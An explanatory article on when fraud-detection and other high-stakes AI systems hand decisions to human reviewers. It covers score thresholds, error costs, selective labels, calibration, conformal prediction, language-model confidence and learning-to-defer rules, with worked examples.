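# Human Override of AI Decisions in Fraud Detection and Other High-Stakes Settings

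## From risk score to decision, and where a person can overrule it

Human override means that a person's decision replaces one that an AI system made or recommended. Banks and online merchants use it in fraud detection, where a model scores every payment and staff review some of them. Judges work similarly with the risk-assessment tools that some courts use for bail, as do loan officers and doctors with models that predict default or disease. The AI is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to estimate how likely a new one is to turn out badly. It handles far more cases than people could read. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, use online fraud as their example and assume that analysts review the hardest 5% or so of purchases while the software decides the rest.

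### One payment, two thresholds

Suppose someone orders a pair of headphones from an online shop and pays by card. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how such an order is checked for fraud, writing from inside one e-commerce company, Booking.com. Engineers turn the order's data into features, such as what the customer is buying, which device they are using and how the account has been used before. A model trained on older orders labelled as fraudulent or legitimate converts these features into a risk score. A decision system then combines the score with rules that fraud investigators have written by hand, and either lets the order through, asks for extra verification, blocks the order or opens an investigation.

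The score alone does not settle which of these happens. Somebody has to choose cut-off points, and the usual arrangement has two. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes it for a score S between 0 and 1, with a lower threshold L and a higher threshold H:

- approve if S ≤ L
- send to review if L < S < H
- block if S ≥ H

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the actual score thresholds for one large, unnamed online merchant. The merchant's model is a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, and it scores transactions from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves transactions scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refuses those scoring 617 or above (3.2%). A fraud analyst decides the 14.7% in between, known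 as the review band. Merchant-specific rules also send analysts some transactions from outside the band, amounting to 6.2% of the dataset.

About 15% of the transactions the researchers studied in the band were fraudulent. The band's share of all transactions is nearly the same, but this is a coincidence. The fraud rate also shows why one shouldn't read the score as a percentage. If a score of 550 meant a 55% chance of fraud, more than half of the transactions in the band would be fraudulent.

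The analyst who opens one of these cases sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the approximate location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the purchase, refuse it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who investigates further and may call the customer to ask whether they made it. Escalation usually gets the right answer but takes time. Amarasinghe and colleagues used this workflow in an experiment on how analysts use model explanations, and counted each escalation as ten minutes.

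Some developers now want a language-model agent to do at least the first review in place of an analyst. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave such an agent the middle-scoring cases from a simulated set of mobile-money payments, along with tools for looking up transaction details, the reasons behind the score, connected accounts and similar past cases. On a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, while applying a threshold to the classifier's score was right 71.7% of the time. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent written rationale for each error. The study tested only one agent on synthetic data, and I would not be surprised if a better agent did better with real files.

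### Two ways to be wrong, and how rare fraud is

A false positive is a legitimate payment that the system or the reviewer treats as fraud, and a false negative is a fraud that passes as legitimate. The two errors cost this merchant different amounts. After a false negative, the real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back, and the merchant loses the goods and owes the card processor a surcharge. Too many false negatives also bring penalties and attract more fraudsters. After a false positive, the merchant may lose the sale, and sometimes the customer.

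Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the transaction. For a wrongly refused customer, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the purchase, for an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase value. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected cost per dollar of the transaction is 3p for approving and 0.8(1 − p) for refusing. These costs are equal when p is about 21%. At 15%, the average for the band, approving a $100 order costs $45 on average and refusing it costs $68, so a merchant who knew nothing more should approve. An analyst adds value by telling the 15 frauds in every 100 such orders from the 85 honest ones. The weights are rough, and the researchers assumed 50% because they had no data to separate lost sales from retried ones. The calculation also covers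 only the merchant's losses and leaves out any harm to the refused customer.

How often either error occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly fraudulent. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking regulator and central bank, counts 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion payments with European cards in 2024, or 0.015%. For remote payments, mostly online, the rate was 0.068%. Among 100,000 remote payments, a detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments would catch about 61 of the 68 frauds but also flag about 1,000 honest payments. Only about one flag in seventeen would be right. A detector with low error rates can therefore still send reviewers mostly false alarms, and the review band, at 15% fraud, already has a far higher share of fraud than payments overall.

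Risk also differs from confidence, which is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The model is 99% confident both when it labels a payment with a 1% risk of fraud "legitimate" and when it labels one with a 99% risk "fraud". Confidence is lowest at a risk of 50%, but a review band need not be centered there. At a risk of 15%, the model is fairly confident that the payment is legitimate, but a merchant may still want a person to check it because a missed fraud costs much more than a false alarm. Deng adds that a score ranks cases but does not show whether the evidence behind it is recent and representative enough to justify acting without a person.

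### Three points at which a person can step in

A person can intervene earliest before any action takes effect, when the system defers the decision and the payment waits for a reviewer. There may be no machine decision to overrule at this point, so the reviewer overrides the system by going against its score or its explicit recommendation. Whether a review comes "before" depends on which action is meant. *Transaction risk prevention*, a documentation page from the payments company Stripe, shows an example payment with a risk score of 68 in the merchant's manual review queue. The card network has already approved that payment, so the review comes after the network's action but before the merchant's next step.

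An override after the system has acted is a reversal. Tax and colleagues distinguish actions that block a customer's request immediately from later actions that don't block it, such as an investigator cancelling an order that the system had let through. A reversal can also favour the customer, such as by reopening a blocked account. Reversals seldom undo all the harm. A merchant can refund a charge but may never recover the goods, and a court that releases a detained defendant cannot give back the weeks spent in jail. The case for intervening early is therefore strongest when the first action would do irreparable damage.

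The third kind of override changes the rule rather than the decision in a single case. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how a merchant can change the level at which the system blocks payments, and according to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, teams regularly adjust thresholds based on fraud rates, false declines and the effect on customers. Investigators at companies like Booking.com also write new rules when they spot an attack that the model misses, and keep them in force until the model can detect it. A rule can become useless soon after that because fraudsters change their methods. One change to a threshold or rule can alter the outcome for thousands of customers whose files nobody opens, so it is a much larger exercise of power than overriding the decision on a single order, though it may look like routine maintenance.

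The powers that the European Union's AI Act lists for overseers mostly concern individual cases and stopping the system. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

### The reviewer and the person affected

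The reviewer and the cardholder may both want to overrule the same decision. The reviewer has the authority to change the outcome and sees patterns across many cases, but has to infer what happened. The cardholder knows whether they bought the headphones, but usually can't change the decision directly. They can answer the senior analyst's call, complain to customer service, try another card, or dispute a charge afterwards. A dispute comes closest to an override because it can get the money back. A defendant is in a weaker position than the cardholder and has to persuade a judge.

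Asking the customer to confirm a suspicious payment is often sensible for card fraud, because the fraudster is usually someone else with stolen card details. It is less reliable for credit transfers, because a customer who believes a scammer will confirm the payment. According to the EBA and ECB, cases in which the fraudster manipulated the payer into sending the money made up 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Customers also bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud, so they have more to lose where their confirmation is less reliable.

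### The outcomes that a decision hides

Suppose the system refuses the headphones order. If the merchant had approved it, they would probably have learned in time whether it was fraud, because the cardholder would either have disputed the charge or not. A refused order leaves no charge to dispute. Investigators may strongly suspect fraud, but as Tax and colleagues point out, a suspicion is not a label, so the merchant cannot count the blocked order as a known fraud.

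The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have come back for the hearing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict missed hearings and new crimes, but earlier bail decisions have removed those outcomes from the record for everyone in detention. The released defendants are not a random sample either, since judges picked them partly for reasons that no database contains.

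Outcomes are missing mainly for the cases that people refuse. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. Where the model would have refused a loan that an officer had made, repayment records showed whether the officer had been right. Where the model would have lent and the officer had refused, there was no repayment to check. D'Amour notes that bad loans, which are visible, hurt the lender, while mistaken refusals, which are not, hurt applicants who would have repaid. Similarly, a fraud analyst who approves an order despite a suspicious score will eventually find out whether that was wise. An analyst who refuses an order that the model rated as fairly safe may never find out, and could repeat the same mistake for years.

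A model that learns only from approved cases can make errors that more data of the same kind won't fix. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models whose decisions shape the data they later learn from, gives a small artificial example. The model accepts only one group in the population, and every accepted case has the same outcome. Retraining on those cases pushes the model's single parameter to the largest value allowed, because nothing in the data favors a smaller one. The rejected cases might have corrected this, but the model never receives their outcomes. Merchants can get some of the missing evidence by approving a small random share of suspicious payments, though this lets some frauds through.

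Even the outcomes that do come in are late. According to Tax and colleagues, a manual investigation takes minutes to days, and outside notifications of fraud take days to weeks. This delay matters because, as Deng proves, without some assumption about how fraud changes over time, the same record of past cases is compatible with a current error rate of either zero or 100% among the payments a system now handles automatically.

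Anyone who runs such a system therefore has to work out when it should hand a case to a person, how that person's override should work, and what the model can learn from the result when half of the possible outcomes are never observed.

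## What a model's confidence score shows

A fraud score can be read as a probability only after checking it against what happened to earlier payments. The model is calibrated if about 30% of the payments scored 0.30 turn out to be fraudulent, about 60% of those scored 0.60, and so on. At the online merchant described above, a score of 550 out of 1,000 did not mean a 55% chance of fraud. Decisions about when to bring in a person depend on calibration. On costs alone, that merchant should refuse an order once the risk of fraud passes about 21%, but it can't apply this rule if a score of 0.21 could mean a risk of 2% or 60%.

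### How to measure calibration

A data scientist can check calibration by sorting past payments with known outcomes into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). A reliability diagram then plots the fraction of payments in each bin that were fraudulent against the bin's average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, computes it with ten bins:

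ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |fₘ − sₘ|

Here n is the total number of cases, nₘ is the number in bin m, sₘ is their average score, and fₘ is the share of them that were bad. Perfect calibration gives a value of zero.

A tiny expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead in fraud detection because nearly all payments fall in the lowest bin. For example, a model might correctly score 999,000 of a million payments close to zero and give the other 1,000 an average score of 0.95, though only half of those are frauds. The ECE would be 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.45 = 0.00045, even though the scores are far too high in the range where the merchant refuses orders. A reliability diagram would make this error obvious.

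A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify fraud. For example, if 0.068% of remote payments are fraudulent, a model could simply give every payment a risk of 0.068%. Researchers therefore measure ranking separately, often with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can rank well even if its scores are far from the true probabilities, and fraud models are prone to this because of how engineers often train them.

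### Why a score of 0.5 need not mean even odds

Fraud is so rare that some learning algorithms largely ignore it. A common remedy is undersampling, which keeps every fraud in the training data but only a random share of the legitimate orders. Suppose a certain kind of order has one fraud for every 999 legitimate orders. If engineers keep 0.13% of the legitimate ones, the training data contain one fraud for every 1.3 legitimate orders. The model then learns to score such orders at about 0.43, though the real risk is 0.001.

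The distortion is easy to undo on paper. Undersampling multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/b, so multiplying the model's odds, s/(1 − s), by b recovers the real ones. Solving for the probability p gives the correction that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, derived:

p = b·s / (b·s − s + 1)

For s = 0.5 and b = 0.0013, this is 0.00065 / 0.50065, or about 0.13%. If 0.13% of all payments are fraudulent, this value of b makes the two classes equal in number, and a raw score of 0.5 then means a payment is about as risky as the average one. The chance of fraud reaches 50% only at a raw score of about 0.9987. The merchant's 21% break-even point would correspond to a raw score of about 0.995.

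Real card data show a similar pattern. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) plotted classifier scores for 2.4 million cards over 15 days in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a study of which cards investigators should check. They had trained the classifier on balanced data, but only 0.13% of the cards were fraudulent.

| Raw score | Risk by the formula, b = 0.0013 | Fraud share that Carcillo and colleagues observed |
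|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 0.35% (scores from 0.49 to 0.51) |
| 0.95 | 2.4% | 23.33% (all scores above 0.95) |
| 0.99 | 11.4% | 61.90% (all scores above 0.99) |

The observed shares in the lower two rows should be higher than the formula's, because they include cases with higher scores as well as those at the listed score. The formula also doesn't account for the classifier averaging two models trained on different data.

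Almost all the cards scored nearest 0.5, which appears to be the point of greatest uncertainty, were legitimate. An investigator would have to check about 285 of them to find one fraud. The most uncertain cases were near the top of the scale, where even among cards scored above 0.99, nearly four in ten were legitimate. A system that sends reviewers the cases with raw scores closest to 0.5 would therefore waste most of their time.

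### Repairing the scores

The formula is exact only if the model has fitted its undersampled data perfectly. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford tested it on simulated data with known probabilities in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024). In one setting, the average risk was 2.1% and the model's scores were all too close to 0.5. The formula missed the true risk by about 1.3 percentage points, more than half the average risk.

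The alternative is to learn the correction from past cases that played no part in training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·s

Isotonic regression fits a step function whose only restriction is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It can follow almost any shape, but Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, warn that it overfits small datasets. Platt scaling cut the error to about 0.02 percentage points in the simulation above, but Phelps and colleagues also prove that it can't correct a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. Undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant, so in that case Platt scaling has to use log(s / (1 − s)) as its input instead of the score s. The right correction depends on how the model is wrong, and engineers have to check the result on fresh data.

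Liu measured how resampling affects calibration, and how well the effect can be corrected, on five public datasets, none of them about payments. Undersampling raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, but the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839, so a team that monitors only ranking would hardly notice the problem. SMOTE, which adds artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, raised the ECE only to 0.061. Platt scaling then lowered it to 0.021 and isotonic regression to 0.025. The formula did not help after SMOTE, probably because the artificial cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The most imbalanced of these datasets had 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, whereas Carcillo and colleagues had more than 700 legitimate cards for each fraudulent one, so the effect on calibration could be different in fraud detection.

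Selective labels limit any recalibration of this kind. A merchant has almost no outcomes for transactions that score above its refusal threshold, so its probabilities in that range are mostly extrapolated from lower scores.

### Two reasons for being unsure

A risk score of 15%, even if perfectly calibrated, doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Suppose a customer orders headphones to a new address. Some such orders are gifts and some are thefts, and if the recorded data look the same in both cases, more training won't separate them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the shop has just opened in a new country. The data might distinguish frauds from honest orders there perfectly well, but the model has been trained on too few orders from that country to do so. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as labelled cases come in.

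A score of 15% doesn't show whether the training data included many similar cases or only a few. One partial test is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their scores, which should all be close to 15% if similar cases are plentiful and vary widely if they are scarce.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected squared error of an AI decision into four parts: ambiguity in the case itself, imperfect learning, limited data and systematic bias. The system hands a case to a person when the ambiguity is too great, and uses the person's answers to reduce the bias and the uncertainty from limited data. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian's intention at one intersection may make the same mistake at similar ones, so a single correction can improve many later decisions.

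The researchers assume that the person always knows the right answer, which matters a lot for ambiguous cases. An analyst who looks at the same fields as the model faces the same ambiguity. Resolving it takes new information, such as calling the customer to ask whether they placed the order. Aleatoric uncertainty is thus inherent only relative to the data on the screen, and a phone call can remove much of it (less if a scammer has already persuaded the customer to pay). With epistemic uncertainty, a person can help without any new facts about the order. An analyst who knows the new country may judge the case well, and the confirmed outcome gives the model an example to learn from.

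### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases and after drift

Models don't reliably become less confident when a case is unfamiliar. A decision tree sorts every payment into one of the groups it formed in training, and none of those groups is reserved for payments unlike any seen before. If fraudsters start taking over old accounts with clean histories, a model that has learned that such accounts are safe may give the fraudulent payments a risk of 1%, and no reviewer will see them.

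Drift makes this more common. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, distinguish covariate shift, a change in the mix of payments, from concept shift, a change in how likely a payment with given features is to be fraudulent. They measured covariate shift in three months of in-store payments with Belgian cards. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from, taking better performance to mean that the two days differed more. The days fell into four groups: working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and school holidays.

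Shifts like these are predictable and fairly harmless. Adding the type of day to the fraud model's inputs improved detection slightly on average but worsened it in two of five test weeks. The comparison also needs no fraud labels, so a bank can run it the next morning. Concept shift is harder to detect because it shows up only in outcomes, which arrive late. In the meantime, even a simple rise in fraud makes the scores miscalibrated. If the odds of fraud triple and nothing else changes, 25% of payments with a previously calibrated risk of 10% will be fraudulent.

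### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into "sure" or "unsure" with a guarantee about errors. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use it to decide which cases a person should see. In the version that treats frauds and legitimate payments separately, it works like this:

1. Set aside past payments with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
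2. For each one, compute a misfit: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A fraud with a score of 0.30 has a misfit of 0.70, and a legitimate payment with the same score has a misfit of 0.30.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, say 10%. Sort the misfits of the n frauds from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 frauds, this is the 90th. Do the same for the legitimate payments.
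4. For a new payment, try both labels and keep each one whose misfit is no larger than its cut-off.
5. If exactly one label remains, act on it automatically. If both or neither remain, send the payment to a person.

Suppose the cut-offs are 0.70 for frauds and 0.40 for legitimate payments. Only the label "legitimate" is kept when a payment's score is below 0.30 (1 − 0.70), and only "fraud" is kept when it is above 0.40. Between those scores both labels are kept, so a person decides. This procedure doesn't require calibrated scores.

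The method guarantees that a new fraud keeps the label "fraud" with a probability of at least 90%, and likewise for legitimate payments. If the new fraud comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it keeps the label in 90 of them. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would make no statistical difference.

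The two classes need separate cut-offs because an overall guarantee is of little use when one class is rare. A system that labels every remote payment legitimate is right 99.9% of the time and finds no fraud. On 15 datasets, Singh and colleagues found that the overall guarantee sometimes covered under 1% of the rare class, and that separate cut-offs raised this coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports that separate cut-offs also held up for money laundering, covering 86.6% to 99.8% of illicit transactions, depending on the target.

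A "sure" verdict of fraud can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a merchant applies the cut-offs above to 100,000 remote payments, 68 of them fraudulent. About 10% of the legitimate payments, or 10,000, would score above 0.40 and get a "sure" verdict of fraud, along with at most about 61 real frauds. Fewer than one in 100 of those verdicts would be correct, and the guarantee would still hold. If the merchant lowered the tolerated error rate for legitimate payments to 0.1%, only about 100 would be wrongly labelled as fraud, but nearly all of the other 9,900 would go to the reviewers.

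Known frauds are also scarce, so their cut-off is unstable. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* that a few frauds with very low scores can raise the cut-off sharply, which leaves more payments with both labels. Drift adds more of these confident errors and also breaks exchangeability. Some methods keep adjusting the error rate to hold the long-run average on target, but a fraud team would have to wait for outcomes before making adjustments.

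Even when its assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual case without further assumptions. The procedure also does not detect unfamiliar cases. Singh and colleagues treat a payment that loses both labels as a sign of unusual features, but with only two labels the result depends entirely on the score, so a very unusual payment that scores 0.01 is classified as surely legitimate.

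### Language models' stated confidence

Companies that use language models as reviewers can ask the models how sure they are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models this on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended on the difficulty of the question. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the chance that the guess was close. In the hardest version, where the guess had to be within one year, they put the chance at 34.2% on average, while the chance calculated from life tables was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on this test, with an average expected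 calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The pattern matters for fraud review because reviewers mostly see hard cases, the kind on which the models in this test were overconfident.

Other 2026 results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence each time gives a score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for best at 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the volunteer must have been better than Gemini at telling right answers from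 wrong ones.

The most extreme overconfidence comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7% on the 87 that were valid and still open, but it solved nine (10.3%). Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those whose chances it overestimates, which probably explains part of the gap. The estimates still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher and 7.1% of the rest.

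Training causes part of this overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning made the models more accurate but raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by about 13 percentage points on average. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. Reinforcement learning can make calibration even worse, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency.

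*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) reports that confidence was least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones where the model was least accurate. A bank would therefore do well to treat "90% sure" from a language model as another raw score, and to fit a curve to the model's past verdicts on the bank's own cases. A curve fitted to easier questions would overstate the model's reliability on hard ones.

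## Deciding which cases go to a person

A merchant with calibrated scores knows roughly how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. To decide which payments an analyst should review, the merchant also needs to consider what each mistake would cost, what the review would cost, and how often the analyst gets such cases right.

### Chow's reject option

The usual starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for a classifier that can reject a case, meaning that it gives no answer. Each wrong answer costs 1 and each rejection costs a fixed amount c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two classes. With p as the probability of fraud, it becomes:

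- answer "fraud" if p > 1 − c
- reject if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- answer "legitimate" if p < c

The classifier's more likely answer is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so rejecting the case has a lower expected loss whenever that probability is above c. If c is 0.2, the classifier rejects every case with a risk between 20% and 80%. If c is above 0.5, it never rejects a case, because even a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

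Errors in the estimated probabilities matter under this rule only when they move a payment across a cut-off. With c at 0.2, for example, a payment with a risk of 88% gets the same answer as one with a risk of 96%. Chow assumed that the classifier had the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues later showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values.

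The rule does not account for two differences that matter in fraud detection. It gives the same penalty to a missed fraud as to a refused customer, and the same penalty to every case sent to a person, however good or bad that person's decision is.

### A rule with costs

Let L be the merchant's loss from approving a fraud (not the lower threshold, as in Deng's notation) and C the cost of declining a legitimate payment. A review costs r. The reviewer misses a share m of the frauds and wrongly declines a share f of the legitimate payments. For a payment with fraud probability p, the expected costs are:

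- approve: pL
- decline: (1 − p)C
- review: r + mpL + f(1 − p)C

The cost of a review thus includes the reviewer's own mistakes as well as their time. Review is cheaper than approval if r + mpL + f(1 − p)C < pL. Collecting the terms in p gives the lower end of the review band:

p > (r + fC) / ((1 − m)L + fC)

Comparing review with declining gives the upper end in the same way:

p < ((1 − f)C − r) / (mL + (1 − f)C)

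Chow's rule is the special case in which both errors cost 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake. The two limits then reduce to r and 1 − r, where r corresponds to c.

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed fraud costs $200, a false decline costs $40 and a review costs $4. By the formulas, a reviewer who misses 30% of frauds and wrongly declines 5% of legitimate payments is worth using when a payment's fraud risk is between about 4.2% and 34.7%. Real analysts may do worse. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three analysts, who missed 50.7% of frauds and wrongly declined 12% of legitimate payments when they could see the model's score. With those error rates, the range narrows to between about 8.5% and 22.8%.

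| Fraud risk | Approve | Decline | Review (misses 30%, wrongly declines 5%) | Review (misses 50.7%, wrongly declines 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.00 | $39.20 | $7.16 | $10.73 |
| 10% | $20.00 | $36.00 | $11.80 | $18.46 |
| 25% | $50.00 | $30.00 | $20.50 | $32.95 |
| 50% | $100.00 | $20.00 | $35.00 | $57.10 |

The band also depends on the size of the payment. For a payment a tenth as large, L is $20 and C is $4, but the review still costs $4. Without a reviewer, the merchant's expected cost is highest at a risk of 16.7%, where approving and declining both cost $3.33. That is less than the price of a review, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth using at any level of risk.

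This reasoning also gives a quick test of whether review can pay at any risk level. A review saves the most where approving and declining cost the same, and at that point both cost LC / (L + C). The reviewer removes a share 1 − m − f of this cost, so review is worthwhile for some payments only if:

(1 − m − f) × LC / (L + C) > r

If a false decline always costs a fifth as much as a missed fraud, the better reviewer starts to save money when a missed fraud would cost about $37. For the analysts in the experiment, the figure is about $64. So a single pair of thresholds for all payments, like the online merchant's 500 and 617, can't be right for both small and large orders. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) handles part of this problem with a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case.

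The formulas assume that the reviewer's error rates are the same at every level of risk, which probably overstates the reviewer's accuracy at the low end. A fraud with a score of 5% has data similar to an honest order's, so an analyst reading the same data may well miss it too. If so, m is higher there and the band should start at a higher score.

### Why low confidence is a poor trigger

Many systems hand over the cases about which the model is least confident. The table shows that this can be a poor choice. At a risk of 50%, where confidence is lowest, the merchant should decline the payment without a review. The better reviewer would still approve 30% of the frauds, and those cost far more than turning away every customer at this risk level, so declining would be best even if reviews were free. At a risk of 10%, the model is fairly confident, but a review is the cheapest option.

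Low confidence shows that the model may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is poor at spotting a rare form without pigment, so a rule based on confidence would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, a doctor who knows another condition very well should see cases of it even when the model is fairly sure.

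The same reasoning applies to bias. If a judge is more biased against a group of defendants than the model is, sending the judge more of that group's cases will make the group's treatment worse. A confidence rule can't account for this because it uses no information about the judge.

### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed that the system use past decisions by both the model and the person to learn when to hand over a case. They called this learning to defer, and proved that it reduces to Chow's kind of rejection when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They lacked good data on real decision-makers, so they tested the idea on partly simulated ones, including one that was strongly biased and one whose accuracy varied between groups. Deferral improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system in these tests.

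Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the approach its standard form. It has two parts: a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. If all mistakes cost the same and review is free, the best rejector compares two probabilities:

defer if P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right | x)

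Here x is the information the system has about the case. The expert may know more, such as what a customer said on the phone. The rejector doesn't need that information, and only has to learn that the expert tends to be right on similar cases. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains that when review has a cost c, a case should go to the expert only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by at least c.

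Minimising the number of mistakes directly is hard, because a small change in a neural network's settings usually leaves that number unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" as an extra label and train the network to put weight on the true label, and also on "defer" when the expert got that case right. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, choosing the label with the most weight gives the optimal rule.

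Suppose a payment has an 80% chance of being legitimate, and an analyst would judge such payments correctly 90% of the time. The ideal network gives each option a weight equal to its chance of being right divided by the sum of all three chances, 1.9. "Legitimate" gets 0.8 / 1.9, or 42%, "fraud" gets 0.2 / 1.9, or 11%, and "defer" gets 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. The payment goes to the analyst because "defer" has the largest weight.

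This version of the rule maximises accuracy, which can be the wrong aim in fraud detection. With the error rates from the experiment with real analysts, it would send them payments with a fraud risk between about 19.6% and 63.4%, even if their time were free. At the illustrative costs above, the band that saves the most money runs from 8.5% to 22.8%. The two bands barely overlap, so a merchant that optimised for accuracy would have its analysts read many payments that it should decline, and would approve others that they should have seen. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, criticise earlier research on learning to defer for neglecting unequal costs.

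### Training the two parts together or separately

Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier and the rejector together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will decide. Their example has two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information that the system lacks. The classifier can only separate the labels with a straight line.

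If engineers train this classifier alone, it has to fit both groups and is likely to separate neither well. If they train both parts together, the rejector can learn to send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can fit its line to the smaller group. This minimizes the whole system's errors without a more powerful classifier. The gain should be largest when data are scarce or the classifier is simple, since a more flexible classifier with plenty of data could fit both groups.

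Alves and colleagues object that a classifier trained in this way is weakest on the cases that people normally handle. If the expert in the example calls in sick, the classifier has to decide the larger group's cases with a line drawn for the smaller group. Fraud detection systems will regularly have to decide payments meant for an analyst, such as at night, on holidays and during sudden surges in cases. Many analysts also use the model's score as evidence, but Leitão and colleagues point out that this classifier is useless for advising them because its scores are least reliable on the payments they see.

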